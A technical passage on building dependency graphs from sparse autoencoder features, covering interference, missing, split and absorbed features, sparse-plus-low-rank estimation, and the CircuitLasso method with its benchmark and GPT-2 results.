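A trained SAE can use one direction to read a feature and another to write it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the encoder weights as optimised to extract each feature's strength while minimising interference. If $w_i$ is the encoder row of feature $i$ and $v_j$ is the decoder column of feature $j$, then $w_i \cdot v_j$ is how much of feature $j$ leaks into the reading of feature $i$. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that these values need not follow the same pattern as the cosines between decoder directions. The leak can be mostly one-way, since $w_i \cdot v_j$ and $w_j \cdot v_i$ can differ.

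*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* also gives the encoder that would read every active feature exactly. If $V_S$ contains the directions of the features active on a token, it is

$$W_S = V_S\,(V_S^\top V_S)^{-1}.$$

This encoder depends on which features are active, but an ordinary SAE uses the same encoder for every token. In the plane, when features 1 and 2 are active, the correct encoder row for feature 1 is $\tfrac43(v_1 + \tfrac12 v_2)$, which is perpendicular to $v_2$ and so gives a reading of 1 instead of 0.5. But when features 1 and 3 are active, the same row gives a reading of 0. Training can fit the encoder to some combinations better than others, and it will presumably favour common ones, so the distortion may be worst for pairs that rarely fire together.

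The encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) extracts features one at a time. It picks the best-matching feature, subtracts its contribution from the state, and repeats the search on the remainder. With features 1 and 2 active in the plane, the first two steps estimate their strengths as 0.5 and 0.75, and two more steps raise these to 0.88 and 0.94. An SAE of this kind should give less distorted strengths, although nobody appears to have estimated a dependency graph from one.

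Most SAEs rely on a threshold instead. The SAE of Bhalla and colleagues has 32,768 features and reads an internal state of 4,096 dimensions. If 64 features with random directions are active at strength 1, the interference in any other feature's reading has a standard deviation of √(64/4096) = 0.125. A threshold of 0.5 would let through about one false firing per token, and a threshold of 0.375 about 44. The higher threshold also misses half the firings of a feature whose true strength is 0.5. Trained directions are more clustered than random ones, so false firings would keep recurring in the same pairs of features, which makes them look like edges.

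Because the encoder and decoder differ, a latent with a good decoder direction can also still produce a bad column in the data table. Bal trained an SAE on a network with 22 well-represented features, and the SAE had a near-perfect decoder direction for each. For two of the 22, the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. Each of these two features was the exact opposite of another feature, and the SAE had learned one direction for both. Bal then matched 83 concepts to an SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven matches met a much looser standard, and one of them never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

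### The fixed budget of TopK encoders

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a ReLU or a learned threshold, a feature fires whenever the state lies on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of the other features' values. With TopK, the feature's value must also be among the k largest.

This competition produces negative correlations even without any overlap. Suppose exactly $k$ of $m$ interchangeable features fire on every token. The number of active features never changes, so its variance is zero. That variance is also the sum of $m$ equal variances and $m(m-1)$ equal covariances, so every pair must have a correlation of

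$$-\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

The three readings in the plane also have a fixed sum, so this formula with $m = 3$ gives their correlation of −0.5. The correlation is −0.11 for ten competing features and −0.00003 for a dictionary of 32,768, small enough that any practical penalty would remove it. The effect is also small when measured by counting pairs. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* notes that each token contains $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of active features. With $k = 64$ and the same 32,768 features, an average pair fires together 1.6 per cent less often than independent features would.

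The 64-place budget matters more when only a few features compete for places. Suppose that in recipes, 60 of the places always go to the same features, and ten interchangeable features compete for the other four. Within recipes, those ten have pairwise correlations of −0.11. Over the whole corpus they may correlate positively, because they all fire in recipes and nowhere else, but conditioning on the recipe features reveals the negative links. With a ridge of 0.01, the partial correlation of each pair within recipes is −0.92.

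Very small differences can also decide the competition. One feature in a poorly trained SAE of Bal's was so close to the cut-off that rounding differences between the Linux and Windows builds of the same software changed whether Bal counted it as silent.

A learned threshold avoids the fixed budget altogether, and BatchTopK loosens it. For estimating a graph, either seems a better choice than plain TopK.

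### What conditioning can and cannot remove

Bhalla and colleagues claim that the links of their Ising model avoid this problem, because indirect correlations induced by superposition are "factored out by construction". This is true of correlations that pass through a third measured feature, but conditioning can't remove the error in the two measurements being compared. Suppose A, B and C are independent features with variance 1, B is measured exactly, and B leaks into the readings of both A and C with a weight of 0.3. The readings of A and C then have a correlation of 0.08, which disappears after conditioning on B. But the false links from B to A and from B to C remain, with partial correlations of about 0.28.

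It also works properly only if the third feature is measured well. In the original chain, suppose the readings of A and C are perfect but interference adds independent noise with variance 0.25 to the reading of B. The correlation of A with this reading falls to 0.72, and the partial correlation of A and C rises from 0 to

$$\frac{0.64 - 0.512}{1 - 0.512} = 0.26.$$

A and C now have a false edge between them, even though their directions may be perpendicular to each other and to B's. This is probably the harder error to detect, because inspecting the pair alone gives no sign of it.

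(These two cases use linear readings, where the arithmetic is simple. The argument is the same for an Ising model.)

Links estimated from on/off data also depend on the cut-off, even when the model stays the same. With a cut-off of 0.6, each of the three independent features in the plane counts as on only when it fires alone. No two are ever on together, so an Ising model without a penalty gives every pair an infinitely negative link. With a cut-off of 0.4 and a firing rate of 10 per cent, two features have an odds ratio of 1.001 when the third is off, very close to the correct value of 1.

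The synthetic test by Bhalla and colleagues does not settle the matter, because it falls just short of superposition as they define it, where the shapes together need more dimensions than the space has. Counting one dimension for a line segment, their 48 shapes need 126 dimensions, and the space has 128. The shapes do overlap, because Bhalla and colleagues placed them at random, but the space has enough dimensions to hold them without overlap.

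### Checking edges against the geometry

The first check is to compare each edge with the overlap of its two features. This takes three dot products per edge, one between the decoder directions and one for the leak each way. Even for the 57,047 edges of the Gemma 2 27B pilot, the computation is trivial. A leak between two otherwise independent features should give the edge the same sign as the overlap. If the strongest edges mostly have large overlaps of the matching sign, interference is a likely cause.

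In the pilot, edge strength was only weakly related to the similarity of the features' directions, so direct leaks are unlikely to explain most of the graph. However, the comparison did not cover the encoder, and it can't detect false edges caused by badly measured third features.

A large overlap between two features doesn't prove that the edge between them is false. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is structural, so deleting that edge would be a mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared features from two SAEs for GPT-2. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly the features activated. With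 overlaps that large, geometry and co-firing carry nearly the same information.

Activation strengths can help distinguish leakage from real co-occurrence. If feature $i$ fires only because $j$ leaks into it, its activation should rise by $w_i \cdot v_j$ for each unit of $j$. Real co-occurrence need not follow that slope. An analyst can plot the two activations on the tokens where both features fire and compare the slope with this prediction.

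The second check is to estimate the edge again on tokens with little interference. For a pair $i$ and $j$, the interference that the other features cause in the reading of $i$ is approximately

$$I_i = \sum_{l \neq i,j} (w_i \cdot v_l)\, z_l,$$

where $z_l$ is the activation of feature $l$. The analyst computes $I_j$ in the same way and keeps the tokens on which both are close to zero. An edge that disappears on these tokens may have come from interference, although a smaller sample could also be the reason, so it is worth comparing with a random sample of the same size.

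The sum has to leave out $i$ and $j$. A simpler rule, such as keeping only tokens with few active features, creates negative links of its own. If two independent features each fire on half the tokens and the analyst drops every token on which both fire, the correlation among the remaining tokens is −0.5. A rule based only on the other features is safer, because the graph already conditions on those. However, it leaves any leak between $i$ and $j$ in place, so the overlap check is still needed. It also misses interference from features that the dictionary lacks.

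Finally, the analyst can correct the strengths before fitting the graph by keeping the set of features that fired on each token and recalculating their activations with least squares. In the plane example, this turns the readings of 0.5 and 0.5 back into 1 and 1. Bal did something similar for an SAE trained with a penalty on the size of its activations. The correction removed 91 per cent of the reconstruction error and raised the activations by 22.5 per cent on average. For a TopK SAE, it removed 65 per cent of the error and left the average activation unchanged. The correction cannot restore a joint firing that the threshold removed, because a feature that the encoder wrongly set to zero stays at zero.

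## Missing, split and duplicated features

Conditioning can only account for features that have a column in the data table. An SAE's dictionary lacks some of the features a network uses and spreads others over several columns. Both faults change the graph, even if the activations contain no interference.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose five features each depend on a feature $H$ that the dictionary lacks:

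$$X_i = 0.7H + 0.714\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,5,$$

where $H$ and the independent noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are Gaussian with variance 1. None of the five depends directly on another, but every pair has a correlation of 0.7² = 0.49. In a group of $m$ features with equal correlations $\rho$, the partial correlation of each pair is

$$\frac{\rho}{1+(m-2)\rho} = \frac{0.49}{2.47} \approx 0.20.$$

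The graph therefore has ten edges, all false. If $H$ had a column, the graph would have five edges, one from $H$ to each of the other features, each with a partial correlation of 0.41.

Conditioning lowers the link from 0.49 to 0.20 because the other three features serve as a noisy measurement of $H$. A larger group gives a better measurement, so with 100 such features the partial correlations are only 0.01, but there are 4,950 of them. A cut-off on small values would remove these, but not the edges among five features. A penalty is less useful because, with unlimited data, the graphical lasso and neighbourhood selection keep every false edge until the penalty reaches 0.49, whatever the size of the group. The pairs are all alike, so their edges all disappear at the same penalty.

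### A sparse matrix minus a low-rank one

Let $x$ contain the observed features and $h$ the hidden ones, and let $K$ be their joint precision matrix, with blocks $K_O$ (observed), $K_H$ (hidden) and $K_{OH}$ (links between the two). The log-density is, up to a constant, minus one half of

$$x^\top K_O x + 2x^\top K_{OH}h + h^\top K_H h.$$

Completing the square in $h$ turns this into

$$(h + K_H^{-1}K_{HO}x)^\top K_H (h + K_H^{-1}K_{HO}x) + x^\top\big(K_O - K_{OH}K_H^{-1}K_{HO}\big)x.$$

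An analyst who never sees $h$ works with the distribution of $x$ alone, which comes from integrating over $h$. The integral of the first term's exponential is a constant, so the precision matrix of the observed features is

$$\Theta = \underbrace{K_O}_{S} - \underbrace{K_{OH}K_H^{-1}K_{HO}}_{L}.$$

The matrix $S$ (which denoted the sample covariance in earlier formulas) here describes the observed features given the hidden ones. It is sparse if few pairs of them are directly dependent. The rank of $L$ is at most the number of hidden features. In the example, $\Theta = 1.96I - 0.325J$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones. $S$ is diagonal, which gives the correct empty graph, and $L$ has rank one.

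Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, estimate the two parts together. With $\hat\Sigma$ as the sample covariance matrix, they minimise

$$-\log\det(S-L) + \operatorname{tr}\big((S-L)\hat\Sigma\big) + \lambda\Big(\gamma\sum_{i,j}|S_{ij}| + \operatorname{tr}L\Big),$$

where $S-L$ must be positive definite and $L$ can't have negative eigenvalues. The trace of $L$ is the sum of its eigenvalues. Penalising it sets small eigenvalues to zero, just as the lasso does with small coefficients, and so lowers the rank. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The graph comes from $S$ alone.

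### When the two parts can be told apart

Five features with ten real links of equal strength can have exactly the same $\Theta$ as five features with a hidden common cause. No amount of data can distinguish the two cases, so the result depends on $\gamma$. With unlimited data and $\lambda$ close to zero, the estimator returns a hidden cause if $\gamma$ is above 1/3 and ten direct edges if it is below. For a group of $m$ features, the threshold is $1/(m-2)$.

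To rule out such ambiguity, Chandrasekaran and colleagues require that each observed feature has few direct neighbours and that the hidden features affect many observed ones. They measure the first with $\mu$, which is at most the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of $S$, and the second with $\xi$, which is small when the hidden effects are spread out and reaches 1 when they are concentrated on a single feature. The two parts are locally distinguishable if $\mu\xi < 1/2$. For one hidden feature that affects $m$ others equally,

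$$\xi = \frac{2\sqrt{m-1}}{m}.$$

This is 0.8 for the five features, so the condition fails even though $S$ has no edges ($\mu = 1$). If every feature had four direct neighbours ($\mu = 5$), the hidden feature would have to affect about 400 others for the condition to hold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the estimator still solves the five-feature example when $\gamma$ is right.

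The finite-sample guarantee is stricter and, in its most favourable version, requires the number of observations $n$ to be on the order of $\mu^4p$ for $p$ features. With $\mu = 5$ and 131,072 features, that is 82 million independent tokens, ignoring constants. Even then, the guarantee covers only edges with precision entries above roughly $\sqrt{p/n} = 0.04$. Without hidden features, the required sample size grows only with $\log p$.

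### Tests and objections

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 36 observed variables and up to three hidden ones, each linked to 80 per cent of the observed variables. It recovered the right graph when given enough observations. They also fitted it to 216 monthly stock returns of 84 companies and found five hidden variables and 135 edges, with strong links between pairs such as AT&T and Verizon. An ordinary sparse model had 646 edges and fitted the sample covariance less well.

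A shorter list of edges can still be unreliable. Lauritzen and Meinshausen (2012), in *Discussion*, fitted a similar model to the same returns, with a fixed number of hidden variables in place of the trace penalty. Their graph had 136 edges, but only 28 appeared in more than half of 2,000 resamples.

Two simulations gave different results on whether the low-rank part helps. Giraud and Tsybakov (2012), in *Discussion*, hid three variables from a random graph of 30, took 30 observations, and found no significant improvement over neighbourhood selection. Yuan (2012), in *Discussion*, linked two hidden variables to all 198 observed ones, and modelling them clearly beat the graphical lasso. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Rejoinder*, suggest that the results differ because of how many observed variables the hidden ones affected. That explanation fits the theory, but it would mean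 the method helps only when hidden variables affect many observed ones.

Giraud and Tsybakov also object that an analyst cannot check the conditions on real data. Wainwright (2012), in *Discussion*, calls the required sample size quite restrictive and suggests aiming for approximate recovery when the two parts are not exactly identifiable. Later theory is not much more encouraging. Peng and Shen (2026), in *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models*, prove exact recovery for a more general version only when the sample grows with the square of the number of features. For 131,072 features, that is about 17 billion observations. They attribute part of this requirement to their proof, so the method may need fewer observations.

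### Applying the method to SAE features

Nobody appears to have fitted a sparse-plus-low-rank model to SAE features. One obstacle is scale, since the solvers that Chandrasekaran and colleagues cited in 2012 handled at most several thousand variables. Another is that the method assumes Gaussian data. *Ising Models with Latent Conditional Gaussian Variables* (Nussbaum and Giesen, 2019) removes the second obstacle by splitting the links of an Ising model into a sparse part and a low-rank part. The Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues fitted to SAE features has no low-rank part, so its links include any effects of missing features.

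A more basic problem is that many missing features are probably narrow concepts that affect only a few others, and the method handles such features worst. It seems better suited to broad influences that no single feature captures, such as genre or position in a document. The rank of $L$ is also a poor count of missing features because, according to *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning*, the low-rank part absorbs spurious correlations that come from small samples or a misspecified model. This can make the sparse part more accurate, but it makes $L$ harder to interpret.

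The sign of $L$ matters too. Peng and Shen note that regressing out a common signal, or holding a sum of variables nearly fixed, adds a low-rank matrix to $\Theta$, whereas a hidden cause subtracts one. In brain imaging, removing the average signal of the whole brain creates negative correlations that are absent from the raw data. A TopK encoder similarly fixes the number of active features. The original estimator can't represent this effect in $L$, so it may put spurious negative edges in $S$. Peng and Shen's version allows both signs in $L$.

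### Reconstruction error

The part of the internal state that an SAE fails to reconstruct acts as unmeasured variation. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues write in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) that SAE features are generally not enough to reconstruct the input accurately. The encoder still reads the whole state, including directions that have no feature. If a missing feature contributes to the readings of two measured ones, those two can get a false edge, because an analyst can't condition on the missing feature.

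A missing feature can also change the features that the dictionary does have by mixing with them, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls "hedging". In the paper, one synthetic feature fired with probability 0.2 when another was on and 0.1 when the other was off. An SAE too narrow to hold both features learned a mixture of them when the sparsity penalty was low, while a full-width SAE learned them separately. Any edge from the mixed feature describes some combination of the two.

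An SAE user can observe part of what is missing, unlike the analyst of stock returns, because the error $h-\hat h$ is available for every token (here $h$ is again the network's internal state). The user can add the error's leading principal components to the table as unpenalised control columns. If one of these equalled the missing feature $H$ plus noise of variance 0.25, the false partial correlations among the five features would fall from 0.20 to 0.11. Real components would probably mix many missing features and help less.

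### Near-duplicates

Suppose features B and B′ each fire on 100 of a million tokens and share 99 of them. Feature A also fires on 100 tokens, 50 of them with B and 49 with B′. The correlation between the duplicates is 0.99, and A has a correlation of 0.50 with B and 0.49 with B′. At a penalty of 0.05, neighbourhood selection gives:

| Feature to predict | Coefficient on A | Coefficient on B | Coefficient on B′ |
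|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.45 | 0 |
| B | 0 | – | 0.94 |
| B′ | 0 | 0.94 | – |

The regression for A selects B because of a single token. If A had fired on the one token where B′ fires but B does not, the regression would have selected B′. The regressions for B and B′ leave out A, because each duplicate already predicts the other almost perfectly. The AND rule therefore keeps only the edge between the duplicates and leaves A with no edges, despite its correlation of 0.50 with B. The OR rule keeps the edge A–B but still misses A–B′.

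Near-duplicates made up most of the tiny components in the Gemma 2 27B pilot, which used the AND rule. These pairs may have been isolated because each feature hid the other's links, even if the pair has many related features.

### Splitting

A larger SAE often replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Muchane and colleagues give the example of a dog concept that includes corgis and greyhounds. If a dog feature and a vet feature each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens and fire together on 200, their correlation is 0.20. Suppose the dog feature splits into ten breed features that each fire on 100 tokens, 20 of them with the vet feature. Each breed feature then has a correlation of only 0.063 with the vet feature, so a penalty of 0.1 removes all ten edges. If the vet feature also splits into ten, the original edge becomes 100 possible edges with correlations of 0.02.

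An Ising model handles the change of scale better. With the other breeds off, the odds ratio between each breed and the vet feature is 312, the same as for the original dog feature. But each estimate now depends on 20 joint firings instead of 200. The breeds also exclude one another, which adds strong negative links among them. The number of edges therefore depends partly on dictionary width, so comparing edge counts between dictionaries of different sizes means little.

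### Absorption

In *absorption*, a general feature does not fire on tokens where a more specific feature fires. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which does not fire on "short" because the feature for that word already covers it.

The sparsity penalty favors this. Suppose the general and the specific concept have perpendicular unit directions $g$ and $s$, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to a penalty on the sum of activations. A single feature in the direction $(g+s)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs the same state with an activation of 1.41. So the SAE lowers its loss by giving the specific feature part of the general direction and switching the general feature off.

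Absorption can reverse the sign of a link in the graph. Suppose a context feature fires on 2,000 tokens. The general concept is present on 1,000 of them, the specific concept is present on 100 of those 1,000, and neither appears anywhere else. Without absorption, the general and specific features have a partial correlation of +0.23 given the context feature. With complete absorption, the general feature fires on 900 tokens, never together with the specific one, and the partial correlation is −0.21. If the general feature is silent on 30 per cent of the specific feature's tokens, the partial correlation is +0.10, and it becomes negative above about 53 per cent.

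Without the context feature, the correlation would fall from 0.32 to −0.0003. An analyst would then see no link at all.

### How common the faults are, and why they occur

Most measurements of absorption use spelling, because the right answer is known for every word. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which finds the features that best detect a word's first letter and then looks for words they miss. It counts a concept as split if adding another feature raises the F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, by more than 0.03. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts absorption as full only if all the main features are inactive and one other feature supplies at least 40 per cent of the missing signal.

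Absorption rates vary by letter. *C²R* (2026), which adds a training penalty against splitting and absorption, reports rates below 10 per cent for Q, J and X on Gemma-2-2B. Rare letters did no worse than common ones, and weak evidence suggested that absorption rises slightly with letter frequency. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* infers from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, that absorption is worse when few features are active per token.

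An analyst can infer little about a particular edge from these averages. In the context example, complete absorption of the specific feature gives the general one an absorption rate of only 10 per cent but reverses the link between them. First letters are also unusually simple concepts, so the rates may not apply to the features an analyst wants to study.

Recent theory treats these faults as consequences of the training objective. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something slightly different, in which specific concepts such as apple and banana collapse into one shared fruit direction. If $k$ of these concepts are active and each differs from the shared direction by $\alpha$, separate features cost $\lambda k$ in sparsity, where $\lambda$ is the price of one active feature. A shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2k$. Sharing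 is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

On synthetic data, this formula predicted the change to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings tested. A dependency graph can't contain an edge between apple and banana once they share a column.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming anything about the true features. It explains splitting and absorption by how nonnegative activations and the sparsity penalty interact with the data. It also finds that splitting can eventually stop as the dictionary grows, at a point where the features group the data along rays. Such a stable dictionary would make graphs easier to compare, but its features needn't match human concepts.

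### Repairing the table

Duplicates are the easiest fault to repair. An analyst can look for pairs of features that have very similar decoder directions and fire on nearly the same tokens, then add their activation columns. In the example, the merged feature has a correlation of 0.50 with A, and no second copy remains to hide the edge.

For split features, one option is a *group penalty*, which makes the coefficients of related features become zero together:

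$$\lambda\sum_g \sqrt{|g|}\,\|\beta_g\|_2.$$

Here $\beta_g$ contains the coefficients of group $g$, and $|g|$ is the number of features in the group. In the regression for vets, the ten breeds have a combined covariance of $\sqrt{10}\times0.063 = 0.20$ with the target, but the factor $\sqrt{|g|}$ also raises the entry threshold by $\sqrt{10}$, so the group enters at the same penalty as a single breed would. The group penalty therefore keeps the breeds together without making their link to vets easier to detect. Summing the ten columns into one restores the original correlation of 0.20 but hides any breed that behaves differently.

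*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* builds families of general and specific features based on how often they fire together, and these families could serve as groups. However, absorption removes the joint firings that reveal a family. A better sign of absorption is that two features have overlapping decoder directions but rarely fire together in contexts where both would be expected. In the example with $g$ and $s$, the cosine between the general and specific features is 0.71. Adding 0.71 times the specific activation to the general column restores the strength that absorption removed, 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The repaired column is useful for estimating the general feature's links with other features, but its link with the specific feature partly reflects the repair.

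Muchane and colleagues designed their SAE to prevent this kind of absorption. Each general feature has its own small SAE for specific features, which runs only when the general feature is active. On Gemma 2-2B, this also improved reconstruction. But the design allows only one specific feature per general feature on each token. The positive links between a general feature and its specific features, and the negative links among those specific features, are therefore built into the design and aren't evidence about the model.

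A wider dictionary can reveal a hidden common cause. If it contains the missing feature $H$, five edges to $H$ should replace the ten edges among the five features. Adding all the wider dictionary's columns to the existing table would create many duplicates, so it is safer to add only features without a close match there. A wider dictionary may also split or absorb features that the narrower one represented well, so neither dictionary can serve as the reference for judging the other.

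Another check is to retrain the SAE from a different random seed. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that TopK SAEs learn quite different features from one seed to the next, and propose a training method that gives more consistent ones. To compare two graphs, an analyst can match features by decoder direction and count how many edges between matched features recur. An edge that appears with only one seed may be an artifact of that dictionary, but recurring edges can still be false, because the training objective favors absorbing general features whatever the seed, and a narrow concept can be missing from every SAE.

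## Estimating influence from one layer to the next

A graph of features from one layer has undirected edges, and the precision matrix adds a false edge between two features that both affect a third. Both problems shrink when the features come from different layers, because the network computes its layers in a known order.

### What the order of computation provides

To use this order, an analyst regresses each feature only on earlier ones, so every edge points forward. If two independent features in layer 1 both contribute to a feature in layer 2, no regression conditions on their shared effect, so the false edge between them doesn't arise.

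The choice of predictors still matters. Suppose A is in layer 1, B in layer 2 and C in layer 3, each with variance 1, and

$$B = 0.6A + 0.8\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad C = 0.5A + 0.5B + \varepsilon_2.$$

A affects C along two routes. One passes through B, and the other is the residual stream, which carries A's contribution past layer 2. With unlimited data and no penalty, the regression for C gives:

| Predictors of C | Coefficient on A | Coefficient on B |
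|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.80 | – |
| B only | – | 0.80 |

Only the regression with both predictors gives the direct effects. Skipping layer 2 gives the total effect of A, which is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Leaving out the part of the residual stream that carries A also gives B a coefficient of 0.8, which overstates B's total effect of 0.5 by 0.3 because A is a hidden common cause.

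Which earlier layers an analyst should include as predictors depends on where the features come from. If the features describe the outputs of separate attention and MLP layers, any earlier output can reach a later layer directly, so all earlier outputs should be included. If they describe the residual stream, the state after layer 3 depends only on the states after layer 2, at the same token and earlier ones. A complete description of the layer-2 states would therefore make layer 1 redundant, but an SAE's description is incomplete, so layer-1 features can still carry information that the layer-2 features lack.

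### CircuitLasso

Yin and colleagues turn this idea into a method called CircuitLasso. They record the activations of $N$ components, which can be neurons, attention outputs or SAE features, on $M$ prompts and put them in a matrix $X$ with one row per component. They then minimise

$$\|X - A^\top X\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the coefficient of component $i$ in the regression for component $j$. The first term is the total squared prediction error, and the second is the lasso penalty. A matrix without further restrictions could contain loops, in which two components each predict the other, and methods that search for loop-free graphs are slow. CircuitLasso avoids the search by fixing most entries at zero. With three locations in order, the matrix must have the form

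$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & A_{12} & A_{13} \\ 0 & 0 & A_{23} \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where each $A_{ij}$ is now a block of coefficients from one location to a later one. This *block-triangular* form rules out loops and splits the problem into separate lasso regressions, one group per location.

The version for SAE features is less complete. It fits one pair of layers at a time:

$$\hat A_{i,j} = \arg\min_{A}\ \|Z_j - A^\top Z_i\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1,$$

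where $Z_i$ contains the features of layer $i$. If layers 8 and 12 form the pair, the coefficients include every route through layers 9 to 11, so they estimate something closer to total dependence. Adding the intermediate layers as predictors would fix this but create near-duplicates. In GPT-2 small, for instance, Yin and colleagues found features for words ending in "-self" in every layer from 8 to 12, so a regression for the last one would have four versions of the same concept to choose from.

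Before fitting, CircuitLasso averages each activation over the tokens of the prompt. This lets a regression detect information that attention moves between positions, without modeling where it goes. But averaging also weakens brief signals in long prompts and discards word order. In "He said that himself was hungry", "hungry" comes after "himself", and GPT-2's attention never moves information to earlier tokens. A feature that fires on "hungry" therefore can't affect one that fires on "himself", but a regression on averages can still link them.

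Because a language model is deterministic, Yin and colleagues call the part of $X$ that the regression leaves unexplained *linearisation error* rather than random noise. It is the gap between the network's nonlinear computation and the best linear approximation over the chosen prompts. They do not assume that this error is independent of the predictors, and they do not claim that the coefficients equal causal effects. They aim only to find which components influence which others.

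Yin and colleagues defend this aim by arguing that a real dependence will generally have a nonzero linear coefficient. To trust an edge, however, an analyst needs the converse, which fails because a curved relation or a missing feature can also produce a nonzero coefficient. They reply that the penalty filters out weak dependencies whatever their origin, which makes the graph "conservative". The penalty does remove weak edges, but it keeps the strong edge created by a strong hidden common cause.

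### Accuracy on known circuits

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers whose true circuits are known by design. Yin and colleagues used its 16 main synthetic cases and a more realistic one, in which a model must identify who receives something in a sentence. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one edge carried its value from a different prompt. EAP-ig is a more accurate version that uses integrated gradients.

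The error measure counts the edges that have to be added or removed to turn the estimated graph into the true one. The per-case results also allow a comparison with a graph that has no edges at all:

| Method | Mean errors, all 17 cases | Mean errors, 16 synthetic cases | Missed edges, synthetic | False edges, synthetic | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 2.23 | 0.85 | 33.7 |
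| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.35 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | – | – | about 60 |
| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0 | 0 |

As Yin and colleagues set out to show, CircuitLasso is nearly as accurate as EAP-ig and about three times faster. But the true graphs are tiny: the 16 synthetic cases have 53 edges in total, and nine of them have only two each. Even a graph with no edges therefore has an error of only 3.31. CircuitLasso reduces this by 29 per cent, to 2.35, and EAP-ig reduces it by 34 per cent.

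CircuitLasso found about 43 per cent of the true edges, and about three quarters of the edges it drew were correct. In four cases it found no true edges. The largest error count in the set was 11, in a case with eight true edges. CircuitLasso found two of them, missed six and added five false ones, so it did worse than the empty graph, which would have made eight errors. EAP-ig had the same result in that case.

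The realistic case raises the average error counts. The means over all 17 cases imply about 16 errors on it for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, and about 12 for plain EAP. Plain EAP, the gradient method that needs the least compute, therefore did best on the only case that resembles ordinary language, although a single case is weak evidence.

The speed advantage depends on the prompts. CircuitLasso needs one forward pass per prompt to collect activations, while EAP-ig needs a further forward pass and a backward pass. The regression has its own cost, which grows with the square of the number of locations. For prompts that are short relative to the network's width, Yin and colleagues guarantee that CircuitLasso is faster only if the number of tokens exceeds

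$$\frac{L(L-1)}{24\,S\,(2+f)\sqrt{\epsilon}},$$

where $L$ is the number of locations, $S$ the number of transformer blocks, $f$ the expansion factor of the MLP layers and $\epsilon$ the solver's tolerance. With 12 locations in GPT-2 small and a tolerance of one in a million, this is about 76 tokens, ignoring constants.

### The GPT-2 case study

None of the benchmark cases uses SAE features, so the evidence for that version comes mainly from a case study. Yin and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists have labelled as grammatical or not, and fitted a regression between each pair of consecutive layers. Each layer has 32,768 features, so the regressions have 11.8 billion possible coefficients in total, and there are fewer sentences to estimate them from than there are features in a single layer.

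A final regression predicted the grammaticality label from the features of layer 12. Yin and colleagues picked interpretable features with large coefficients, such as those for "-self", hunger or thirst, tiredness and closing punctuation. They then traced each one back through its strongest predictors in earlier layers.

Some of the resulting paths are plausible. The "-self" concept continues from layer 8 to layer 12. One feature in layer 9 combines two concepts from layer 8, and a feature in layer 11 keeps only "himself" from a broader "-self" feature in layer 10. An edge from hunger in layer 9 to eating in layer 10 matches the order a person would put them in. But the paths also include the reversed edge from eating to hunger and the spurious one from hunger to "-self". Since Yin and colleagues chose the paths for readability, we can't tell from the figure what share of all edges is sensible.

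The final regression also predicts the linguists' labels, not GPT-2's output. Its best test accuracy was 72.8 per cent. With the heaviest penalty, which left almost no nonzero coefficients, accuracy was still 69.1 per cent, about the same as calling every sentence grammatical. The features at the root of each path therefore add only a few percentage points of accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the graph by removing features and by removing single edges. When they removed features from GPT-2, their circuits performed about as well as those of SHIFT, a method based on interventions. They removed each edge from the fitted regression instead, by setting its coefficient to zero and recalculating the prediction. The edge test therefore shows which coefficients matter to the regression, but not whether GPT-2 uses the same connections.

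Yin and colleagues also used CircuitLasso to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. On Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and had slightly higher accuracy. However, the task used features from only one layer and, as they note, amounts to training a sparse linear classifier, so it doesn't test how well CircuitLasso estimates edges between layers.

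### Arrows within one layer

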